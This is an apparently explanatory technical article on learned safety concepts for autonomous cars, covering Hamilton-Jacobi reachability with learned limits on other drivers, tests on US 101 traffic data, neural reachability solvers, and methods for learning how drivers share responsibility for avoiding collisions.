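The learned concept marks as safe about an eighth of the states in the worst-case unsafe set. The braking and constant-velocity concepts mark slightly more of them as safe, but they also mark as unsafe many states from which the ego vehicle could escape even a hostile driver, because they assume the ego vehicle never reacts. Under constant velocity, a car on course to hit another in 1.5 seconds counts as unsafe even if a small steering correction would prevent the crash.

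The learned concept's extra 0.15 per cent comes from the limit on the ego. Restricting the contender can only shrink the unsafe set, so a state can become unsafe only if the ego needs a control that its own limit forbids. This is an odd reason to call a state unsafe, since an autonomous car in danger could use its full braking and steering whether or not a human would. But the effect is small.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often the concepts would disagree in traffic, because the grid gives as much weight to a car pointing 60 degrees across the motorway as to one driving straight along it. The slice in which both cars point straight ahead, with the ego at 18 m/s and the contender at 25 m/s, is more informative. There, the learned unsafe set is much narrower than the worst-case one, which reaches into the neighbouring lanes. Under the learned concept, a contender in the next lane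 cannot swerve as sharply as its tyres allow, because it must leave the ego a permitted way to respond. Leung and colleagues say the narrow shape reflects the practical assumption that nearby drivers will stay in their lanes.

When the contender approaches from behind, both players' controls are at the extremes of their ranges in the worst-case game, whereas the limit in the learned game rules out the contender's hardest acceleration. The researchers consider the learned game's behavior closer to what drivers expect, since it would be unreasonable to plan for the car behind to accelerate aggressively into one's own car.

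Two seconds is a short horizon for these speeds. Suppose the ego is travelling at 30 m/s, 35 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s, and both brake at 8 m/s². After two seconds, the other car has stopped, and the ego is 5 metres behind it and still moving at 14 m/s. Unless the ego steers away, it will crash, but the crash won't count because it happens after the horizon ends. A longer horizon would add such states to the unsafe sets, and might change how much of the worst-case set the learned concept treats as safe.

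### Real traffic on US 101

The researchers then applied the four concepts to NGSIM, a public set of vehicle trajectories recorded on the US 101 motorway in Los Angeles. The recordings contain no collisions, so they expected every moment to count as safe. The next table summarises each concept's values, where negative means unsafe.

| Concept | Minimum | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
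|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | −0.38 | 0.24 | 4.04 | 4.30 | 9.36 |
| Learned | −0.37 | 0.23 | 4.17 | 4.42 | 9.54 |
| Braking | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.52 | 4.96 | 10.94 |
| Constant velocity | −0.01 | 0.55 | 4.21 | 4.52 | 9.52 |

The learned and worst-case concepts nearly coincide at the dangerous end of the range, though the learned concept is slightly more cautious at the 5th percentile. Further up the range, its values move towards those of the constant-velocity concept. Leung and colleagues describe it as behaving like a hybrid of the worst-case and constant-velocity concepts.

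The learned concept seems to lose little caution in close encounters. But the limits were learned to stop ordinary traffic from counting as unsafe, and these figures show almost no gain at the boundary between safe and unsafe. The advantage in the mean comes largely from situations that every concept already classifies as safe. The narrower unsafe set may still matter for cars driving side by side, an effect that a percentile over all the traffic could easily hide. Counting how often the two concepts classified the same moment differently, and noting where the cars were each time, would settle this.

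A more basic weakness of the test is that its data contain no collisions, so it can reveal false alarms but not missed hazards. A function that returned 100 for every state would pass perfectly. Braking is the only one of the four concepts that classifies every recorded moment as safe, but the researchers consider it over-optimistic and warn that it could make an autonomous car overconfident. They acknowledge that the statistics cannot show which concept is best. They would need data from crashes or near-crashes to see whether, and how early, each concept gives a warning.

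### Drivers who break the limit

The assurance no longer holds once a contender does something that the learned limit excludes. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that better learning can make the limits match real behaviour more closely. They add that a separate detector can flag unusual events that the safety concept does not cover. Sushant Veer, one of Leung's colleagues on the paper, had already worked on such detectors.

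A detector would help with a driver who has been weaving for the past minute, because the car could widen its margins in advance. It would help much less with a neighbour who drives normally and then swerves. The 1.30 per cent of states that the learned concept treats as safe are, by definition, states from which a sufficiently hostile driver could force a collision within two seconds. If the ego is in one of them when the swerve begins, it may have no escape left by the time the detector responds. Most real swerves are less dangerous than the worst one possible, so the ego will often get away. But accepting these states means accepting some crashes that a worst-case concept would have prevented, in exchange for being able to drive in traffic at all. That trade seems reasonable to me because human drivers make it constantly, but the number of extra crashes depends on how often drivers break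 the limit, which nobody measured in these experiments.

### More cars, more dimensions

The value function covers one contender at a time, so in traffic with several cars, the group computes it separately for each pair of ego and contender. The researchers say that this works well in practice and that, in some settings, a problem with many vehicles reduces exactly to pairs. However, if the car in front brakes on a motorway while a lorry is close behind, the ego may have a safe response to each of them but none that is safe for both.

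Solving for all the vehicles together would avoid this, but the computation on a grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the scene. The grid for the group's 2020 road tests used seven quantities and took about 70 hours to compute. A third car would add at least four more: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. At the same resolution of about ten points per quantity, the grid would be 10,000 times larger and take about 80 years to compute.

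Leung and colleagues hoped eventually to replace the grid with a neural network. In DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, a network takes a state and a time and outputs the value. To train it, developers sample states and times, measure how far the network is from satisfying the HJ equation there, and adjust it to reduce the error. Unlike with a grid, the memory required doesn't grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

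Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) have since extended this approach in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. They tested a solver on problems with up to 80 dimensions, the largest being an artificial network with a known solution. In their most relevant experiment, two cars meet at a bottleneck beside a stranded vehicle, and one must give way early for both to get through within eight seconds. After about an hour of training, the cars succeeded in 99.71 per cent of 100,000 simulated runs, compared with less than 4 per cent for each of two earlier methods. However, the cars coordinate with each other, so the test gives little evidence about hostile or careless drivers. In a separate test, a safety filter built with the method kept a small radio-controlled car from colliding over ten laps, at speeds of up to 1.5 m/s.

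These solvers cannot handle the learned concept's game as they are. Feng and colleagues assume that each control has its own fixed upper and lower bounds and that the best choice is always at one of them. Under the learned limit, the best choice can lie inside the range and depends on what the other driver does. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its solver finds the two players' best controls numerically during training and so allows more complicated sets of controls. But the players' sets must still be independent, and the order of play must make no difference, a condition that Proposition 1 shows can fail.

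Accuracy also declines as the number of dimensions grows. Li and colleagues checked their network's predictions against simulations that used the network's own controls. When the network predicted that the evading player would stay safe, the player did so in 99.1 per cent of simulations with 10 dimensions and 96.4 per cent with 50. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) likewise reports that DeepReach needs a lot of data and works less well on high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics and constraints.

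A network that overestimates the value can mark an unsafe state as safe, while one that underestimates it makes the car needlessly cautious. Standard training penalises both errors equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests a condition that, if it held everywhere, would keep the learned value from exceeding the true one. Two earlier solvers violated it at 25 to 52 per cent of sampled states. The paper's method, which aims slightly below the true value and penalises errors on the dangerous side more heavily, violated it at 1 to 3 per cent.

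The proof that this method never marks an unsafe state as safe applies to the exact solution, not to the trained network that approximates it. The gap shows in simulations of a pursuit game between two aircraft, described by six numbers. Givens and colleagues started the runs from states they had verified as safe, against a pursuer trained to cause collisions. The evader still crashed in 7.8 per cent of runs with their safety filter, compared with 9.8 per cent with DeepReach and 16 per cent with no filter.

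Grid methods have also improved. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a three-dimensional problem 112 times a second on a single graphics processor and a four-dimensional one 61 times a second. At that speed, a robot could recompute its unsafe set whenever conditions changed, such as when a road turned icy. But the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and modeling two cars that can change speed takes at least five: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each car's speed.

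Driving research has used both routes. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) approximates the sets with reinforcement learning and large-scale data to handle high dimensions. *DualShield* (2026), a planner for interactive traffic, still computes a worst-case set in advance and looks up values while driving, much as Leung's group did in 2020. So the computational limit has eased considerably since 2022 for engineers who can accept approximate values. For the learned concept, someone would still have to build a neural solver that handles the shared limit and show that its errors are small enough near the boundary.

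### From recorded traffic to a working car

The experiments in the 2022 paper evaluate the learned concept only on a grid or on recorded traffic. No car, real or simulated, used it to drive, and Leung and colleagues list closed-loop testing as future work. In a recording, the other drivers' actions are fixed. If an autonomous car used the concept to decide when to brake or merge, nearby drivers would respond, and the car might end up in situations that the recordings do not contain. The group ran closed-loop tests in 2023, but those were for its later work on dividing responsibility.

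No public evidence shows that NVIDIA uses the learned concept in a deployed vehicle. In June 2026, NVIDIA said the safety layer of Halos, its safety system for autonomous vehicles, consists of "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning. On its web page *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the company says that Halos pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, but does not name the concept behind them. The home page of NVIDIA's *Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research (ASPIRE) Group*, which Marco Pavone leads, lists run-time guardrails and rule-aware models among the group's research themes, but does not mention the learned concept.

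Once fitted, the learned concept is deterministic. It consists of two slopes, a geometric formula and a table of values. An engineer could place it behind an AI driving model as an independent check, as Leung and colleagues proposed.

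## Learning how drivers share responsibility for avoiding a collision

In the 2022 paper's game, the ego is solely responsible for meeting the shared limit. Human drivers divide this responsibility, and the division depends on the situation. A driver coming up behind another car expects to be the one who brakes, and a driver waiting at a junction expects to let crossing traffic clear. Leung and various co-authors have since tried to measure from recorded driving how road users divide responsibility for avoiding a collision. They express the division as a set of numbers, written γ, called a *responsibility allocation*. They have defined γ in two ways, with scales that run in opposite directions.

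### Two definitions of a share

In a small example, two agents start at positions 0 and 1.5 on a line, control their own speeds, and must stay at least 1 unit apart. The barrier function is $b = (x_1 - x_2)^2 - 1$, which is 1.25 at the start. With $\alpha(b) = b$, $b$ may fall at a rate of at most 1.25. At this distance, $b$ falls three times as fast as the gap closes, so the agents may approach each other at a combined speed of at most about 0.42.

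Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, split this joint condition into one condition for each of the $N$ drivers:

$$\nabla b\cdot g_i(x)\,u_i + \frac{1}{N}\big(\alpha(b) + \nabla b\cdot f(x)\big) \ \ge\ \gamma_i, \qquad \sum_i \gamma_i \ge 0.$$

The first term is the effect of driver $i$'s own control on the barrier function. The bracket is an equal share of the margin before anyone acts, where $f$ describes how the vehicles move if nobody steers or accelerates. A γ of zero means an even share of responsibility, and a higher γ means a larger one. In the example, an even split lets each agent approach at up to 0.21. Setting γ to 0.3 for the first agent and −0.3 for the second lowers the first agent's limit to 0.11 and raises the second's to 0.31.

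Because the γ values add up to at least zero, the separate conditions together imply the joint one. Cosner and colleagues prove that the vehicles stay in the safe set if they move as the model predicts and every driver always has, and uses, a control that meets their own condition. If one driver fails to meet their condition, the guarantee no longer holds unless the others exceed theirs by enough to compensate. Separate conditions are also practical because a car can check its own without knowing what the other drivers are doing with their pedals at that instant.

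Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility by what a driver gives up. They start from a *safety filter*, a module that changes a planned control as little as possible so that it meets a safety constraint. Engineers normally put such a filter on one vehicle. Remy and colleagues imagine a single filter acting on all the drivers at once, with a weight on each driver's departure from the control they wanted. For two drivers, it minimises

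$$\gamma_1\,(u_1 - u_1^{\text{des}})^2 + \gamma_2\,(u_2 - u_2^{\text{des}})^2$$

subject to the joint barrier condition, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A large weight makes it costly for that driver to depart from the plan, so here a lower γ means more responsibility.

Suppose the first agent wants to move at a speed of 1 and the second at −1. They would close at 2, so together they must give up about 1.58, which they divide in inverse proportion to their weights. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the first gives up 1.27 and the second 0.32, so the first backs away at 0.27 while the second keeps advancing at 0.68. (The full version also adds a small penalty on large controls and tolerates slight violations when no control meets the constraint.) In the 2023 definition, the same motion would give the first agent a γ of about 1.4 and the second about −1.4.

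### Tests on Boston traffic

To apply their definition to cars, Cosner and colleagues needed a safety measure that responds directly to acceleration and steering. They projected both cars forward for one second at constant speed and heading, then subtracted a margin of 0.4 metres from the smallest gap between them. They trained a neural network on nuScenes recordings of city driving in Boston's Seaport district to output γ from a labelled image of the scene and the two cars' relative states. Their data did not include lane directions, so they kept only pairs of cars whose headings were within 100 degrees of each other, which excluded head-on encounters.

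Their loss, like the one in the 2022 paper, penalises records that break the limit. This penalty alone does not determine γ, because a driver may have acted as she did because she wanted to or had to. The researchers therefore added a small reward for raising γ, which tightens each driver's condition around what that driver did. In effect, they assume that each driver did little more than she had to.

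The network learned that a car has more responsibility when the other car is ahead of it than when the other car is behind it, and that a car stopped at a junction has a large share when another car is crossing. Cosner and colleagues then used the network in a safety filter. They ran 120 ten-second traffic simulations and made the ego car's planner reckless by adding 1 m/s² to the acceleration it output.

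| Filter | Human records that break its limit | Safety violations in simulation | Time off the road | Distance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 43.99% | 0.833% | 1.48% | 290.21 |
| Even split | 8.13% | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309.21 |
| Learned | 9.51% | 0.833% | 0.54% | 307.84 |

The safety figures correspond to one, three and one of the 120 runs. A difference of two runs could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the learned shares are safer than an even split. The evidence against the worst-case filter is stronger. Human drivers broke its limit in 44 per cent of the held-out records. With this filter, the car covered about 6 per cent less distance than with the learned shares and spent nearly three times as long off the road. Human drivers broke the learned limit slightly more often than the even-split limit, even though the researchers had fitted the learned limit to human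 driving. The reward for raising γ probably explains this, since it moves the limit closer to the recorded behaviour.

Cosner and colleagues also used γ to analyse two crashes. In the first, a car was crossing a junction when another ran into it from behind. For more than two seconds before the crash, the rear car had the higher γ, and it broke its condition badly several times while the front car mostly met its own. The researchers conclude, as most people would, that the rear driver was responsible.

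The second crash is harder to judge. One car was driving along a road when another turned onto it. The turning car had the higher γ at first, but the two values became similar as it entered the lane. Both cars broke their conditions, but the car already on the road did so by much more just before the impact because it kept accelerating. Cosner and colleagues call the merge irresponsible but hold the driver on the road "ultimately culpable". Someone who started from right of way could instead blame the turning driver for creating the danger. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is subjective and one of many possible interpretations.

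### Recovering the weights from human drivers

Under the 2024 definition, learning γ means finding the weights that would make the filter produce the controls people actually used. If the two agents were recorded moving at −0.27 and −0.68 but their weights were unknown, we could start by guessing equal weights. The filter would then predict 0.21 and −0.21, both about 0.47 too high. Each predicted speed rises by 1.58 for every unit increase in $\gamma_1$, so $\gamma_1$ has to come down. Gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.05, moves it from 0.5 to 0.35, then to 0.27, and eventually to 0.2.

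With more agents and limits on their controls, no such simple formula exists. But the filter is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly, and software can calculate how its solution changes with the weights. Remy and colleagues could therefore train a neural network to produce the weights from the state of the scene by passing the error back through the filter. Only conflicts provide information about the weights, because the filter does not change desired controls that already satisfy the constraint, whatever the weights are.

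The method recovered the weights that the researchers had used to generate artificial data for two and six agents, despite added noise. This mainly confirms that the optimisation works, because the same filter had produced the data.

For human data, the researchers reused the 2022 paper's recordings of drivers swapping lanes in a simulator. The recordings do not include what each driver wanted, so the researchers wrote a rule for it. Under this rule, each driver wants to reach the centre of the other lane, and steers towards it more sharply the further down the road the car is. A driver who is ahead wants to accelerate at up to 2 m/s² to widen the gap, and a driver who is behind wants to hold speed. The researchers also built in a symmetry, so that if two cars swap places, their shares of responsibility swap too. Without this symmetry, a network trained on one encounter did poorly when the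 cars were in positions not covered in its training data.

Remy and colleagues first fitted the model to a single encounter, in which one car started 3 metres behind the other and 2 m/s faster, overtook it, and changed lanes first. Early on, the slower car had more responsibility, because it braked when its driver, under the model's assumed rule for what drivers want, wanted to change lanes. After the pass, the faster car's responsibility rose, because its driver now wanted to change lanes and the other car was in the way. They find this intuitive. However, the rule assumes that the urge to change lanes grows as a car moves along the road, so part of the rise may come from the rule instead of the driver.

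Fitting the model to every trial in which a faster car came from behind and overtook showed clearly that the slower driver makes way. Fitting it to the whole dataset gave much the same result, because the faster car overtook in most trials where it came from behind.

The method failed on trials in which the cars started level with each other at equal speeds. It assigned both drivers equal responsibility in every relative position. In these trials either driver could go first, and who did varied between pairs. Because the method uses a single number for each state, it must average over these outcomes. It therefore represents a driver who yields half the time as one who always partly yields, although no driver behaves that way.

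### Allowing for more than one outcome

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, replaced the single number with a probability distribution. Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, the same type of network the 2022 paper used to predict the contender's controls. It draws several sets of weights for a scene and passes each through the filter to obtain controls. In a simulated corridor where two agents split the burden 80 to 20 or 20 to 80 with equal probability, the model recovered both splits.

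They also changed how the filter handles several cars. The 2024 version used only the least safe pair, but the new one imposes a constraint for every pair at once, so six cars need 15 constraints. This addresses the problem of a car caught between a braking car and a lorry.

The real data were five minutes of drone recordings of one junction from the public INTERACTION dataset. The researchers assumed that every driver wants to reach 10 m/s, the highest speed in the scene. They evaluated the model by using its weights to predict the cars' positions over the next second, and compared five ways of restricting γ. They counted a prediction as a miss if it was wrong by more than a metre at any point.

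| Method | Average error (m) | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of controls, without γ | 0.140 | 1.3% |
| Assumed desired control only | 0.406 | 49.3% |
| Two variants that gave every car the same γ | 0.178 and 0.185 | 10.1% and 9.8% |
| Three other variants | 0.209 to 0.221 | 8.7% to 9.3% |

Every variant predicted far better than the assumed desires alone. The researchers expected direct prediction to do best because the filter restricts what the model can output. They do not present their method as a forecasting tool.

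Of the five variants, the two with the lowest average errors had collapsed. They gave all cars equal shares in every scene, so they contained no information about who yields to whom. Most cars at the junction were holding a steady speed, so a model could usually predict them well without working out how they shared responsibility. The other three variants had slightly fewer misses, which Remy and colleagues attribute to unusual cases that the collapsed models could not represent. This is some evidence that γ carries useful information, but average prediction error is a poor test of whether it does.

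Their main example of a meaningful result is an encounter in which one car is crossing a junction, a second is waiting for it, and a third is just arriving. In the comparison between the second and third cars, the model at first allows for the third either speeding up or slowing down. As the third car gets closer, its responsibility distribution shifts towards more responsibility, which fits the custom that the first to arrive goes first. The car already crossing has little responsibility throughout.

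Three of the variants, including the one behind this example, allow negative weights. A driver with a negative weight gains by moving further from her assumed desired control. But she may not have wanted to accelerate to 10 m/s while waiting at a junction. If so, the assumption is wrong and she is no more considerate than anyone else.

### Nobody recorded the true shares

A driver's true γ cannot be measured directly, as her acceleration can. Remy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their 2026 paper, and it affects all the work in this line. In the two-agent example, suppose the agents again move at −0.27 and −0.68, but the first had wanted to stand still instead of advancing at 1. It then gave up only 0.27, and the best-fitting $\gamma_1$ rises from 0.2 to 0.54. The first agent's apparent share of the yielding falls from four-fifths to slightly less than half, although both agents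 moved exactly as before.

The 2023 definition does not assume what a driver wants to do, but it needs the reward for raising γ, and a driver who hangs back because she is in no hurry will seem especially responsible. Neither approach yet separates the caution a driver shows for the sake of others from the rest of her caution. In 2021, members of the group called for human judgements of recorded scenes, which would at least provide something independent to compare γ with.

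Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), who are outside the group, also need a baseline. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, they measure how much each party reduces an impending conflict by changing course or speed. With perfect information, they would compare a person's movement with the best route to that person's goal. Since they do not know the goal, they assume that everyone would otherwise have continued at the same velocity.

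In *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility*, Hsu, Leung and colleagues (2023) instead defined responsibility as how far a driver takes the welfare of others into account. They estimated it counterfactually, by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different choice. They sorted the estimates into levels and built these into an existing trajectory predictor, so that its forecasts on nuScenes included each driver's estimated level of responsibility. This makes the predictions easier to interpret, but it doesn't produce a constraint that a safety filter could enforce.

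*Do as the Romans Do* (2026), a newer project from Leung's Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab, tries to separate motives by comparing people with different goals. It splits the reward that explains each agent's behaviour into a general part that all agents share and a specific part for individual preferences. If drivers heading for different exits all keep a certain gap, that gap probably has more to do with safety than with any one driver's plans. The method separated the two parts in simulations, including one of motorway driving. It could help show what drivers want, but a bad habit that all drivers share would also end up in the general part.

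### Custom and obligation

Even a perfect measurement of how drivers share responsibility would describe only what they usually do. In the lane-swapping data, slower drivers made way for faster ones behind them. In the Boston data, the driver behind had more responsibility, as the first rule of RSS also requires. Both findings may be accurate for their settings, but an autonomous car that learned from the lane swaps would expect slower drivers to yield, and drivers with right of way might reasonably object.

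In one simulation by Probst and colleagues, a robot walks into the path of a slower pedestrian from behind without reacting, and she has to jump aside. Their measure gives her 100 per cent of the responsibility for avoiding the collision, because she did all the avoiding. They call the robot's behaviour "completely unacceptable" and say that the measure has no direct normative interpretation. The same is true of the learned γ. If aggressive drivers routinely push in because others brake, γ will assign the burden of avoiding collisions to those who brake.

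George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one party's action reduces another's collision-free options, compared with the action people would normatively expect in that situation. A driver who does what is expected has no causal responsibility for the other's path. George and colleagues argue that automated vehicles, with their different senses and abilities, require a new ethics for transport, so copying how people drive now is not enough. But someone then has to specify the expected action, and one source they suggest is RSS, which would bring back written rules.

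Leung has also tried prescribing a fair division of responsibility. On its research page, the Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab describes a robot planner by Jasper Geldenbott and Leung with an "inconvenience budget", a constraint meant to divide the work of avoiding a collision equitably. Prescribed and learned shares could be combined, with rules setting the shares in clear cases and data determining the rest. Cosner and colleagues list explicit traffic rules and comparisons of allocations between regions as future work. Such comparisons would help show how much of γ is local custom.

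### Encounters at the edge of safety

All these models learned mostly from encounters that went smoothly, and the five minutes at the junction had too few real conflicts to keep two variants from collapsing. Leung's current project is meant to supply harder cases. In 2025 she won a five-year CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty. Sprague (2025) writes in *Karen Leung wins NSF CAREER Award to build autonomous systems* that the project will develop ways to generate data on how people behave at the edge of safe interaction, models of these interactions that regulators and the public can interpret, and control methods that account for how a robot affects the safety of others.

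In an interview with IEEE RAS, *Karen explores how humans and robots can safely and effectively interact*, Leung says she wants to understand how context, social norms and the history of an interaction influence what people perceive as safe. Studying these influences would come closer to capturing the judgements missing from driving logs than collecting more trajectories would. But perceived safety can differ from actual safety, so the project will need to measure both.

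Leung's team plans to test its algorithms on robots at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where they will have to move around patients, staff and equipment. It would make little sense for a robot and a patient on crutches to share responsibility for avoiding a collision equally, and a hospital can simply decide that the robot should give way.
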